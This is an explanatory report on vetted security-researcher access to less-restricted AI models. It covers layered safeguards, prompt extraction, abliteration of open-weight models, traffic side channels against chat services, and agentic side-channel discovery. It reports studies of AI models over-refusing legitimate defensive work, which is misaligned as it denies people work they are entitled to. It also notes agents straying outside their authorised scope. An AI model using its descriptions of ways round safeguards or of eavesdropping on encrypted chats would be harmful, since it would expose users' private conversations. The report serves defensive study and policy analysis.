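# Access for vetted security researchers to AI models with fewer safeguards

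## Safeguards, dual use and the techniques in question

AI companies train their models to decline many requests that could help someone break into a computer system. These limits also stop people who test systems with the owner's consent, so in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of these testers versions that decline fewer requests. Under this arrangement, known as vetted access, the companies first check who applicants are, how well they protect their accounts and what the work is for. How much difference a less restricted model makes depends on the technique. Side-channel attacks read information from the way a system behaves, and prompt extraction gets a model to reveal instructions that its operator meant to hide. These two techniques are useful test cases because they require very different things besides a model's help.

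### One request, two senders

In December 2025 the makers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a critical flaw that let outsiders run their own code on a server. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how a model responded when a user pointed it to the public notice and asked for a demonstration exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw. The request got a warning or a refusal when it came from an ordinary account, but the same request from an account that OpenAI had verified got working code with notes on how to run it.

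A defender needs exploit code to check a repair. She runs it against her own server, installs the update and runs it again. If the second attempt fails, the update has worked. An attacker runs the same code against servers whose owners have not updated them yet. The difference is whose server the code will run against, and the model cannot determine that from the message. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes the point with a plainer request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a patch or a break-in. The model cannot check whether the code belongs to the user either.

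Knowledge and tools are *dual use* if they serve both defence and attack. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* classes most security work as dual use, including penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weak points) and analysing malicious software.

Anyone can type "I am authorised", so letting people explain themselves is not a reliable remedy. A model trained on many false claims of authorisation may be more likely to refuse a request that includes one. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this. It tested three models on 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, including 21.8% of those in which the student mentioned being authorised and 11.6% of the rest.

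Students may mention authorisation mainly when they make sensitive requests. To check whether this explained the refusals, the team reworded refused requests to leave out the claim of authorisation, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, since a refused request may succeed on a second try, but it suggests that the claim itself caused many of the refusals. The models date from 2024 and the count includes vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so the rates don't describe current models. However, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were still running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

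### The layers of safeguards

*Safeguards* here means everything that limits what a model will do for a user. Developers stack several kinds.

The innermost safeguard is refusal training. The company trains the model to decline clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords, and the model generalises from these, not always well. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which of the students' requests the models had refused. A predictor based only on whether a request contained alarming words or a claim of authorisation did little better than guessing (0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). One based on a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. So the models seem to have learned to avoid certain subjects, which include a good deal of defensive work. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weak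 settings before an attacker finds them, and none of the requests about reading logs.

Companies can also set this boundary differently for particular users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, describes training that makes the model more cautious with accounts flagged as high risk.

Classifiers are programs, separate from the model, that read requests or answers and block or flag those that look harmful. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company runs them on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models. They cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. When a cyber classifier flags a request, the system usually switches to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and notifies the user. The user may still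 get an answer, but a less skilled one. The loss of skill can be large. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5, a stronger public model with the same kind of fallback, performed much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

In July 2026 Anthropic divided the uses its cyber classifiers block into prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high risk dual use", such as exploiting a vulnerability. Security professionals could apply through its ordinary process to have the dual-use blocks lifted, but not the blocks on prohibited uses.

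With some models, most refusals come from the model itself rather than from the classifiers around it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models responded to a set of advanced requests, including building chains of exploits and getting past login checks. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model that summer, responded to 1.5% of them with all safeguards on and 2.0% with the system-level filters off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to accept such work, responded to 95.0%. Removing the filters from Sol therefore made almost no difference on these requests, because the model itself still refused nearly all of them. This is OpenAI's own test, and it counts responses without showing that the answers were any good. Because it used requests at the hard end, it is also weak evidence about routine defensive work, where OpenAI acknowledges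 that its filters do interfere.

The next safeguard is account checks, which are needed because the text of a request cannot show who is asking, as in the React problem. OpenAI relies on identity verification, account security and legal attestations. Anthropic asks individual applicants for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. The process can be quick. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton describes being blocked mid-task and then approved for dual-use work a few days after registering.

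Early in 2026, OpenAI's automatic monitoring could move users whose activity looked suspicious from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. They could regain access to the better model by getting verified. The company said it planned to judge individual requests instead in most cases, which would be less disruptive for people whose work merely looks odd. Verification loosens safeguards, but OpenAI tells verified customers that some remain.

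The last layer is monitoring. A series of requests can look harmful even when each one looks harmless, and a company can see the series only if it keeps records. But firms with confidential work often want zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider stores none of their requests or the model's answers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) makes retention compulsory for members, except for internal work by organisations that already hold an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models, and lets the company narrow or withdraw access when it sees violations. Companies can also monitor the model itself, as OpenAI does by checking all the tool-using work Astra does for customers for signs of misbehaviour. Monitoring cannot recall code that the model has already provided, and OpenAI argues that no single kind of safeguard, including vetted access, is enough.

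### Four routes to a less restricted model

A developer usually has a version of its model without safeguards at some point in training. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls Anthropic's version "helpful-only" and reports a test on it. People outside the developer get less restricted access by one of four routes.

The developer can train a permissive version on purpose. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, of May 2026, was at first little more than this: the company said that it had trained the model mainly to accept more security work, and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test. That changed quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, three months later, for skill at certain tasks as well. By November, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the company was claiming that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks even where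 Astra did not refuse. This matters for anyone trying to measure what refusals cost. With GPT-5.5-Cyber a comparison against the public model came close to isolating permission, while with GPT-6 Cyber it mixes permission with ability. (OpenAI's tiers of access for verified defenders decide who gets which.)

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and switch off its classifiers for chosen users. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it sold one model as two products, according to The Hacker News (2026). The public got Fable 5, which had classifiers. Vetted defenders and operators of critical infrastructure got Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, at the same price. The classifiers made a large difference, since Fable 5 fell back to roughly the level of Opus 4.8 with them on. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that its classifiers matter much less. The comparison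 is loose because the companies used different tests, but they appear to rely on different layers of protection. Switching off classifiers may therefore have a large effect at one company and very little at another.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run it privately and alter it without asking for access. One technique, *abliteration*, weakens a model's refusals while keeping most of its abilities, and has been used on GLM-5.3. The developer cannot check the accounts of people who run a model privately, monitor their use or withdraw their access. Campbell and colleagues argue that this gives attackers an advantage, because they can pick an unrestricted model or train the refusals away, while a defender inside a company has to use the approved model. Some security researchers made a similar complaint about OpenAI's defender tier in November, according to TechCrunch reporting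 relayed by The Vanguard USA. How far the complaint holds depends on how capable the altered models are.

The remaining route is for a developer to offer everyone a weaker model with lighter safeguards. Anthropic says it did not train Opus 5, released in July 2026, specifically for cyber tasks, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5* places it behind Mythos 5 on them. The gap is wider in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Anthropic so lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, but it blocks the same search in compiled programs because, it says, attackers use that more. SecurityWeek reported that the company expected its classifiers to intervene about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. This may be all the access a defender needs if her work is reading her own organisation's code, and she does not have to apply for it.

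### Side channels and hidden prompts

In a *side channel*, information leaks through how a system behaves rather than through its intended output. For example, an electricity meter measures consumption for billing, but anyone who can read it every few minutes can tell when the family gets up and when the house is empty. Computers leak information in the same way through the time a calculation takes, the power a chip draws or the size of the messages they send. Encryption hides what a message contains but may leave its size and timing visible.

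Defenders study side channels because a system can pass every ordinary test and still leak secrets, without crashing or leaving any sign of an intruder in its logs. To fix a leak, they have to measure the system's behaviour, show that it varies with the secret, and change the system so that it no longer does, for instance by making all messages the same length. Such repairs slow the system or use more bandwidth, so an engineer will want to know how much information leaks before making them.

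*Prompt extraction* means getting a model or service to reveal hidden instructions or other hidden text. For example, a shop's website might have a chat assistant with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator that users normally do not see. The prompt instructs the assistant to offer a 10% discount only when a customer threatens to leave. A customer who gets the assistant to repeat that instruction has extracted the prompt and could use it to get the discount.

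A shop can learn from a tester who extracts its system prompt before an attacker does. If the prompt contains a password or a customer's details, the sound fix is to remove them, because telling the model to keep them secret is weak protection. Outsiders also have an interest in seeing system prompts, which may show that a product steers its users in ways its makers have not disclosed.

A related target is a model's hidden reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract this reasoning under a separate category, distillation, which broadly means using one model's output to train another. Its classifiers block requests to repeat the reasoning word for word, without passing them to a weaker model. Users may still ask the model why it did something. Researchers who study this kind of extraction therefore run into a safeguard that protects Anthropic's own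 product, whereas the cyber classifiers mostly protect other people's computers.

### What a refusal can withhold

*Marginal uplift* is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. It is roughly the person's chance of success against a given target with the model, minus their chance without it. Arguments about access depend mostly on the chance without the model, which is the baseline. If working exploit code for a flaw is already public, a model that writes another copy adds little for a skilled attacker, even if the transcript looks alarming. It may add more for a novice who could not have adapted the public copy. The baseline must also include other models the person can use, so a capable open-weight model lowers the uplift from every restricted one.

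One can test a technique by listing what it needs and marking what a refusing model could keep back.

| What the technique needs | What a refusing model could withhold |
|---|---|
| The idea that the weakness exists | Little, once someone has published it; more if the model would have to discover it |
| Expertise to understand and adapt the method | Some; textbooks, papers and colleagues remain |
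| Code that carries it out | Often the most, unless working code is public |
| Data, such as recordings to learn from | Help with collecting and sorting, but seldom the data |
| A physical or network position, such as a probe on a chip or a view of someone's traffic | Usually nothing, since the model cannot supply it |
| The owner's permission | Nothing |

In the React request, the idea and an explanation of it were public, and almost anyone can reach a server on the open internet. GPT-5.5 withheld the code and some of the expertise from the ordinary account, which could have been decisive against an attacker who lacked both. If an attack instead requires physical access, such as a probe resting on the victim's chip, a locked door hinders the attacker far more than a refusal to write the software.

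### Two permissions

People often confuse the two kinds of permission involved in the last row of the table. A provider gives permission to use a model for security work, and a system's owner gives permission to test that system, but having one does not mean a researcher has the other.

A system owner's permission to test the system is separate from an AI provider's permission to use a model with fewer safeguards. A penetration tester with a signed contract but an ordinary account may still meet refusals, as the students in the competition did, and someone with a verified account who uses the model to attack a stranger's server is still breaking in. Anthropic's rules treat these permissions separately. In-house red teams, which attack their own organisation to test it, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance, and a firm that tests its customers'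 systems needs a further approval beyond the one for testing its own. OpenAI also holds verified users to its usage policies.

An owner's permission also covers only certain systems and actions, known as the *authorised scope* of the test. The scope might include the web server but not the payroll database, and reading data but not deleting it. Human testers have always had to stay within scope, but now the tester may be a model acting by itself for hours, and it can go out of scope even when the person who started it holds both permissions. OpenAI advises customers to specify the permitted systems and actions and to enforce them with technical limits. It also tests whether its models stay in scope, and reports that Astra does better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol.

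It can be unclear whose consent a prompt extraction test requires. A shop owns the instructions in its assistant, but an AI company owns the underlying model, and the company's terms may forbid the test even if the shop has asked for it. When the target is the AI company's own hidden reasoning, both permissions must come from that company, which has a commercial reason to refuse.

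## Reading encrypted AI conversations from their traffic

When someone asks a chatbot a question in a café, the café's router can't read the encrypted answer, but it can record the size and arrival time of each piece. Since 2024, several research teams have shown that this record is often enough to infer the topic of the question. The attacker also needs access to the network traffic, so these attacks are a good first test of how much a less restricted model adds.

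### Why the traffic leaks

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Most services stream the answer so that users don't have to wait for all of it, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides what each piece contains but was not designed to hide its size. It adds a fixed number of bytes to each piece, so longer text still produces a larger encrypted piece. If TLS adds 100 bytes, a piece containing "law" travels as 103 bytes and a piece containing "illegal" as 107.

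Methods for speeding up a model add another pattern to the traffic. In speculative decoding, a fast predictor guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. Correct guesses go out together in one large piece. After a wrong guess, the model produces a single token, so the piece is small. Predictable passages therefore travel in larger pieces than surprising ones, and the pattern depends on the text. Padding every token to the same length would not hide this, because the number of tokens in each piece would still vary.

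The first attacks date from 2024. Roy Weiss and two colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of the answers they intercepted and to infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr used timing. According to their abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, they could identify the topic of a conversation with over 90% precision on open-source systems, and on ChatGPT and Claude they could tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language. Providers could make the token-length attack harder by sending several tokens at once, and many already did so for other reasons.

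### Whisper Leak

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a paper by two Microsoft researchers, then examined whether an observer could identify a conversation's topic even when a service groups its tokens. It assumes an observer, such as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi, who only watches the encrypted traffic and wants to know which users are asking about one sensitive subject.

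The researchers used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They put each version to a chatbot 100 times, mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, and recorded only the sizes and timing of the encrypted answers. They then trained programs to distinguish the recordings of answers about money laundering from the rest, and tested them on versions of the question that had not been used in training. They repeated this for 28 models from the major providers.

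Their main measure combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are about the subject, and *recall* is the share of all conversations about the subject that the program flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more of these conversations but also raises more false alarms. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the score is the area under it (AUPRC), which is 100% for a perfect program.

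The best program scored above 98% for many of the models. McDonald and Bar Or put the number at 17 of 28, although their table shows 12 above 98% and five between 97.1% and 98.0%. Sizes revealed much more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score that rounds to 100%, while timing alone gave 64.3%. Google's Gemini models (81.9% to 84.0%) and Amazon's Nova models (71.2% and 77.5%) leaked less.

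The attack could score well in this test and still fail on a real network, because nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, and in real traffic almost none would be. So the researchers also projected their results to a mix of 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the models, they projected that the attack would catch 5 to 20% of the money laundering conversations with 100% precision.

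Suppose an internet provider carries a million ordinary conversations and 100 about money laundering, which is the same ratio. The table converts the projected precision into numbers of people.

| Model | Target conversations caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 50 | about 425 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 5 | 0 |
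| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 10 | about 425 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 5 | about 1,200 |

At 5% recall, the observer misses 95 of the 100 people who asked. That is poor if the aim is to find all of them, but it may be enough for a government that wants to make an example of a few.

The zeros need more caution. For two different models, false alarms jump from none to about 425 per million conversations, with nothing in between. That rate is about one in 2,350, and a fifth of the 11,716 ordinary questions is 2,343. The jump therefore looks like a single false alarm in a test of roughly that size, and "100% precision" would mean that the program raised none. A test that small cannot distinguish a program that never raises a false alarm from one that raises one in every 10,000 conversations. The second program would raise 100 false alarms in a million conversations while catching its 5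 to 20 targets, so most of the people it flagged would not have asked the question.

McDonald and Bar Or call these figures projections and advise reading them conservatively. Microsoft's public account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), repeats the caveat but still concludes that the threat is practical, and gives the range as 5 to 50%. Eight models kept 100% projected precision at 50% recall. The threat does seem practical when the observer can follow up, since a police force could use a list of 120 names drawn from a million even if only 20 belonged on it.

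Other features of the test could make the real figure higher or lower. The programs had to recognise rewordings of one question, whose answers probably resemble each other, while a broader subject such as "political dissent" would produce more varied answers. Real traffic is also noisier than the researchers' own recordings. On the other hand, the attack improved steadily as they added training data, and they looked only at single questions, whereas an observer who watches the same person for a month gets many chances to recognise the subject.

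iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research. That is weak reassurance, because an observer who only records traffic leaves no trace for the victim or the AI company to find.

### Side channels from speculative decoding

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, studied the traffic pattern that guessing ahead produces. They imagined a medical chatbot and an observer who wants to know which of 50 questions about diseases a patient has asked. The observer first records the traffic from each question up to 30 times, then trains a program to match an unknown recording to one of the 50. Choosing at random would be right 2% of the time.

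The team tested four methods of speculative decoding. It also varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At a low temperature, the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

| Method | Where the guesses come from | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of earlier text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
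| LADE | Word sequences the model has already produced | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The large model's own internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

Variety in the answers partly protects users of three of the methods. It hardly helps with REST, whose guesses come from a fixed store and produce a much more stable pattern. The EAGLE figures come from the most realistic test, on a rented server more than 1,500 miles from the user. A timing attack modelled on Carlini and Nasr's reached only 14.4% on that server at the low temperature.

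All of these figures assume that the observer knows the exact wording of the 50 questions. When Wei and colleagues reworded the questions before the test, accuracy fell to at most 40% for REST, 20% for BiLD and 18.8% for LADE. In another test, the observer knew only a list of common diseases, and an answer counted as correct if it named a disease with similar symptoms. The attack then succeeded 23 to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing from the same list. This test is closer to what a stranger on the network could do. The leak is still serious for a patient, but the observer learns much less than they would from reading the conversation.

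The study also found a leak that needs no eavesdropping. A company that uses REST might fill the store with private documents or its customers' earlier conversations. Only text in the store can produce a correct guess, so a user who sees several words arrive together learns that the store contains them. Posing as an ordinary customer, the team tested this on a store of 120,000 conversations from a public collection. They recovered stored text at more than 25 tokens a second and collected about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours. Wei and colleagues recommend that companies put only public text in such a store and remove personal details from it.

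### Padding and batching

The two main ways to hide the pattern in a stream are *padding* and *batching*. Padding adds meaningless characters so that the size of a piece no longer reveals its contents. Batching holds tokens back and sends several together, which gives the observer fewer and coarser measurements. A provider can also inject dummy pieces between the real ones.

When Wei and colleagues padded every piece to 1,024 bytes, the attack did no better than blind guessing, but the text portion of each piece grew 230-fold. (Total traffic grows by less, since each piece carries other data too.) Random padding increased the text five- to eightfold and brought the attack close to guessing for LADE and BiLD, but the attack still identified about 27% of questions with REST. Batching delays the output instead of using more bandwidth. Sending the output of 20 steps at once reduced the attack's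 accuracy from 65% to 9.2% for LADE and from 100% to 52% for REST, but answers reached users in lumps.

McDonald and Bar Or tested less resource-intensive defences against their own attack. Random padding lowered the attack's score on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. On OpenAI's version of the same model, sending tokens in batches of five lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding dummy pieces lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but doubled or tripled the traffic. They chose GPT-4o mini because the defences worked less well on it, and batching worked much better on most of the other models they tried.

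They judged that padding had probably removed the practical risk from current methods, and Microsoft says the same of the version it deployed. The scores alone don't show whether this is right. In the main experiment, Microsoft's GPT-4o mini scored 93.4% with no padding, about the same as the padded version here, and an observer was still projected to catch 5% of targets with no false alarms. Padding makes the observer's job harder but leaves some of the signal in place.

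The newest measurements show why hiding one feature of the traffic gives limited protection. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open-weight models on their own server. From the encrypted traffic, a standard statistical program identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. It also placed the request in the correct one of six categories, such as coding or summarising, 76.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. With only the answer's traffic, it still identified the category 67.4% of the time.

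The team also retrained the program without its statistics on individual packet sizes, and it identified the model as well as before, because the remaining statistics still recorded how much data arrived in each burst. With timing alone, it was right 66.5% of the time, against 10% for guessing. When groups of AI agents worked together, sizes and timing revealed which of ten kinds of task they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy, and timing alone revealed it more than half the time. An observer would probably be less accurate outside the lab, because these tests used small models on a quiet server and the program chose from a short list of answers. The results are still good evidence that padding alone is not enough to hide this information.

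Hiding timing differences slows other parts of a service as well. Many servers store recent work and respond faster when a request repeats it, so an outsider can learn from a fast response what others have asked. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defence that delays fast responses until they look like slow ones. It reports that versions with less delay left differences that an attacker could still use.

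### Who has adopted the defences

Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies and hosts AI models, added random padding in March 2024 in response to Weiss's attack. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and waited until November to publish their paper. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers, which the paper doesn't name, declined to fix it or never replied.

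OpenAI's fix adds a field of random characters to each piece of a streamed answer. According to the documentation for its programming library, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, this padding is on by default and adds a small overhead, and customers can turn it off if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. A customer who does this to save bandwidth makes that choice for all of the application's users, who have no way of knowing.

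Padding may not protect users even when the customer leaves it on. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed seven common ways of building an AI service and found full defences, meaning padding and batching together, in only one, the chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. A smaller firm usually rents a model and builds its own website around it. The firm's server receives the padded answer, unpacks it and streams it to the user one token at a time, so the padding protects the traffic between the two companies but not the traffic between the firm and the user.

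Zhang and colleagues built such a website on GPT-4o and tried to tell which of ten medical topics a conversation was about. They succeeded 92.0% of the time, compared with 73.0% when they observed a direct connection to OpenAI's model. Affected firms include health and legal services, whose users could be harmed most if others learned what they discussed.

Users can protect themselves a little. Microsoft suggests that they avoid asking sensitive questions on untrusted networks, use a VPN (a service that adds another layer of encryption to all of a user's traffic) and choose services that send the whole answer at once.

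### What a permissive assistant would add

Most of what these attacks require is either already public or something a model can't provide. The idea has been public since 2024. McDonald and Bar Or published their code, including the parts that record traffic and train the programs, and Pouryousef and colleagues published their code and data. An attacker also needs recordings of traffic from the particular service, which anyone with an account can collect by asking it thousands of questions. Finally, the attacker needs a position on the network with access to the victim's traffic, without which better software is no use. An internet provider or a security service has that access, and it also has engineers who could do the rest without help.

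That leaves a fairly small group for whom an assistant could matter, such as a person who controls a shared router and cannot program well. The assistant could save them time and reduce the expertise they need by explaining the papers, getting the published code running and adapting it when a provider changes the format of its answers. This help probably does not require a model with fewer safeguards. Most of the work is ordinary data analysis, and a request to train a program that sorts sequences of numbers looks the same whether the numbers come from a stranger's conversation or a factory sensor. A model with stricter safeguards would have grounds to refuse only if the user explained what the recordings were.

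None of these teams measured marginal uplift by comparing people with and without an assistant. The sorting programs were mostly standard statistical tools, several of them older than chatbots.

Zhang and colleagues provide the main evidence on modern language models, which they used in the attack itself. Their system finds recorded conversations whose traffic resembles the victim's, then has language models write and revise a guess at the text. It recovered about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations, including the questions, whereas most earlier attacks had recovered only the topic. Capable models therefore make the attack more effective. However, the team counted a reconstruction as a success if it was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, and the medical questions followed a set form that narrowed the possibilities. The system still needed the network position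 and a large set of recordings from the same service.

The team did this in 2025 with open-weight models on its own machines and commercial reasoning models over the internet, before OpenAI or Anthropic offered vetted researchers a version with fewer safeguards. Whatever language models add to this attack was therefore already available without vetted access. A stronger model might find leaks that nobody has described, as AI agents that search for side channels in hardware and software try to do. In that case, the model would be supplying an idea that was not already public.

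Defenders have the better position here because a firm that wants to know whether its own chat service leaks already has the traffic, the recordings and the owner's permission. Small firms often lack someone who has read the research and can run the test, but an AI assistant can fill that role. The same methods may also help companies monitor their own networks. *Detecting Shadow AI* discusses using traffic analysis to find AI agents that employees run without approval.

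## AI agents that search for side channels in hardware and software

Attacks on encrypted chat traffic require little from a model, because researchers have already published the idea and the code. Side channels inside a phone or a processor are a harder test, because nobody has described all of them and few people can turn a known one into working code. Three research teams reported in 2026 that groups of AI agents could do much of this work. All three used ordinary commercial models, so their results also give some idea of how much refusals hinder it.

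### Why the work needed specialists

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Cached data arrives sooner than data from main memory, so a program that times its own memory requests can sometimes tell what another program on the same chip has been doing. Prime+Probe, a 2006 attack, works this way. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, also exploits the processor's predictions about which path a program will take. The processor starts work on the predicted path early and discards the results if the prediction is wrong, but the work leaves traces in the cache. An attacker can cause wrong predictions that make the processor read secret data, then recover the secret from those traces.

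An expert cannot tell from the code alone whether such an attack will work. Moving one step slightly can remove the leak without causing an error. The details that matter are often undocumented and differ between chips, so researchers who move a working attack to another processor have to measure everything again and may have to reorganise the code. Other programs add noise, so researchers repeat each measurement many times and use statistics to separate a small difference from chance. If they find no leak, the chip may be safe, the measurement may be too crude or the code may be wrong, and it takes experience to tell which.

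Researchers automated parts of this work before they had language models. ABSynthe (2020) built side-channel attacks from experiments on chips, without information about their design, and Osiris (2021) generated and tested instruction sequences to find timing differences. Other security work was also being automated. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, held by the American defence research agency DARPA, as an early case of systems that found and exploited software flaws by themselves.

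### Finding new leaks on the iPhone

An ordinary iPhone app cannot read another app's data, but it can check with the operating system how much storage is free or time how long the phone takes to do a small task. These values shift as other apps run. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system called SCAgent to find out which of these values reveal what the user is doing. They assumed the attacker had already got a harmless-looking app onto the victim's phone, where it ran in the background without special permissions.

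SCAgent works in three stages, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the language model:

- An agent explores popular apps and picks out actions that users might want to keep private. It examined 1,433 actions, and the team chose 18 of them for testing.
- One agent proposes signals that might reveal an action. Another checks each proposal against the documentation and the limits on background apps, and a short test on a real phone then shows whether the signal carries any information. Rejected ideas go back to the first agent as feedback.
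- The model selects a few of the surviving signals, and a ready-made statistical program learns to recognise each activity from a few dozen recordings.

Of 80 proposed signals, 39 passed the checks. Xu and colleagues count all 39 as new on the iPhone, although their list appears to include one twice. Of the rejected proposals, 30 did not distinguish the activities well enough and ten were impossible for a background app, a limit the model had not accounted for.

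The finished attack was 98.1% accurate at identifying which of 100 apps the user had opened, and 96.7% accurate for 100 websites. In Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancy, it distinguished six private actions with 97.1% accuracy. Most of the tests used older versions of the iPhone's software, but in a smaller test on a recent version, accuracy was 96.5% for websites and 82.0% for apps.

Only part of this result is due to the language model. The best earlier attack, which people designed with only partial automation, identified apps 94.1% of the time. Xu and colleagues' own statistical program reached 97.8% using the signals from that earlier attack, so nearly all of the improvement on apps came from better statistics. The new signals helped more with websites, where they raised accuracy from 93.6% to 96.7%.

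The agents' main contribution was to find alternatives to the signals used in earlier iPhone research. Without any of those earlier signals, the attack still identified apps 95.0% of the time and websites 90.1% of the time. Apple could therefore close every leak that earlier researchers had reported and still leave users exposed.

The search was cheap. Exploring an app for private actions cost $1.98 and took just under an hour, and at the reported prices the 80 proposals and their checks cost less than $2 in total. The team describes its own part as installing apps, preparing accounts and matching actions found in Android apps to their iPhone versions. (It used Android for the exploration because agents for the iPhone are less mature.)

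The instructions to the model also contained considerable expertise. They named parts of the phone to investigate, including the graphics chip, the chip for AI tasks and the file system. Several of the most useful new signals came from those parts, although Xu and colleagues point out that the instructions did not list the final signals. The model also started from research papers and a list of known leaks. An amateur would not have known to give it any of this, but anyone can now copy the instructions from the paper.

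The choice of model mattered less than one might expect. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, found 34 usable signals, and xAI's Grok 3 found 19. This ranking is approximate because the published counts of accepted and rejected proposals for each of these models do not add up to its total.

An attacker would also have to get the monitoring app onto people's phones. The team submitted one, disguised as an audio player, to Apple's App Store, and it passed review. They never released the app. They reported the leaks to Apple in January 2026, and Apple was still examining the leaks when the paper was written. One possible fix, updating the values less often, left website identification accuracy above 90%. Another, adding random noise, cut it to about 30%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing, and could disrupt legitimate apps that need accurate values.

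### Rebuilding known processor attacks

In *uGen*, Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could write working demonstrations of publicly known attacks. Examples already exist for most of these attacks, but each is written for a specific chip and program. They tested GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the open-weight Qwen3-Coder, all through commercial services.

Without guidance, the models mostly failed. In ten attempts each at Spectre, GPT-4o produced two working demonstrations and the other models produced none. No model got Prime+Probe to work. The code often looked right but lacked a necessary component or had it in the wrong place.

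The uGen system therefore gives the model a short guide to each component that it gets wrong. One agent writes the code and another runs it and diagnoses any failure. Before anyone uses the system, other agents compare failed attempts with a working demonstration to identify those components and write the guides. If the model still fails with a guide, a human expert revises it. For Spectre, GPT-4o needed eight guides, five of which an expert had to revise. Qwen3-Coder needed six, with one revised, and Claude needed five, with none revised. Guides written for one model worked much less well with another.

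The team also gave Qwen3-Coder different combinations of help on the same ARM processor. The "hardware tools" in the table measure that chip's properties. A demonstration counted as working if it recovered at least half of a secret.

| Help available to Qwen3-Coder | Working Spectre demonstrations in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| One agent with hardware tools | 0 |
| One agent with hardware tools and guides | 5 |
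| Several agents with guides but no hardware tools | 1 |
| Several agents with hardware tools and guides | 7 |

With only ten attempts, the difference between five and seven could easily be chance, but the difference between none and seven is hard to explain that way. When the single agent's code leaked nothing, the agent often blamed the chip's protections or background noise, although the code was faulty.

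With the full setup, the success rate for Spectre on an AMD processor was 90% for Claude, 70% for Qwen3-Coder and 60% for GPT-4o. For Prime+Probe it was 70 to 80%. Results on Intel and ARM chips were similar. A demonstration cost between $1.15 and $3.01 on average and took roughly four to seven minutes. These figures exclude the work of preparing the guides, which required people who already had a correct attack and could label its parts.

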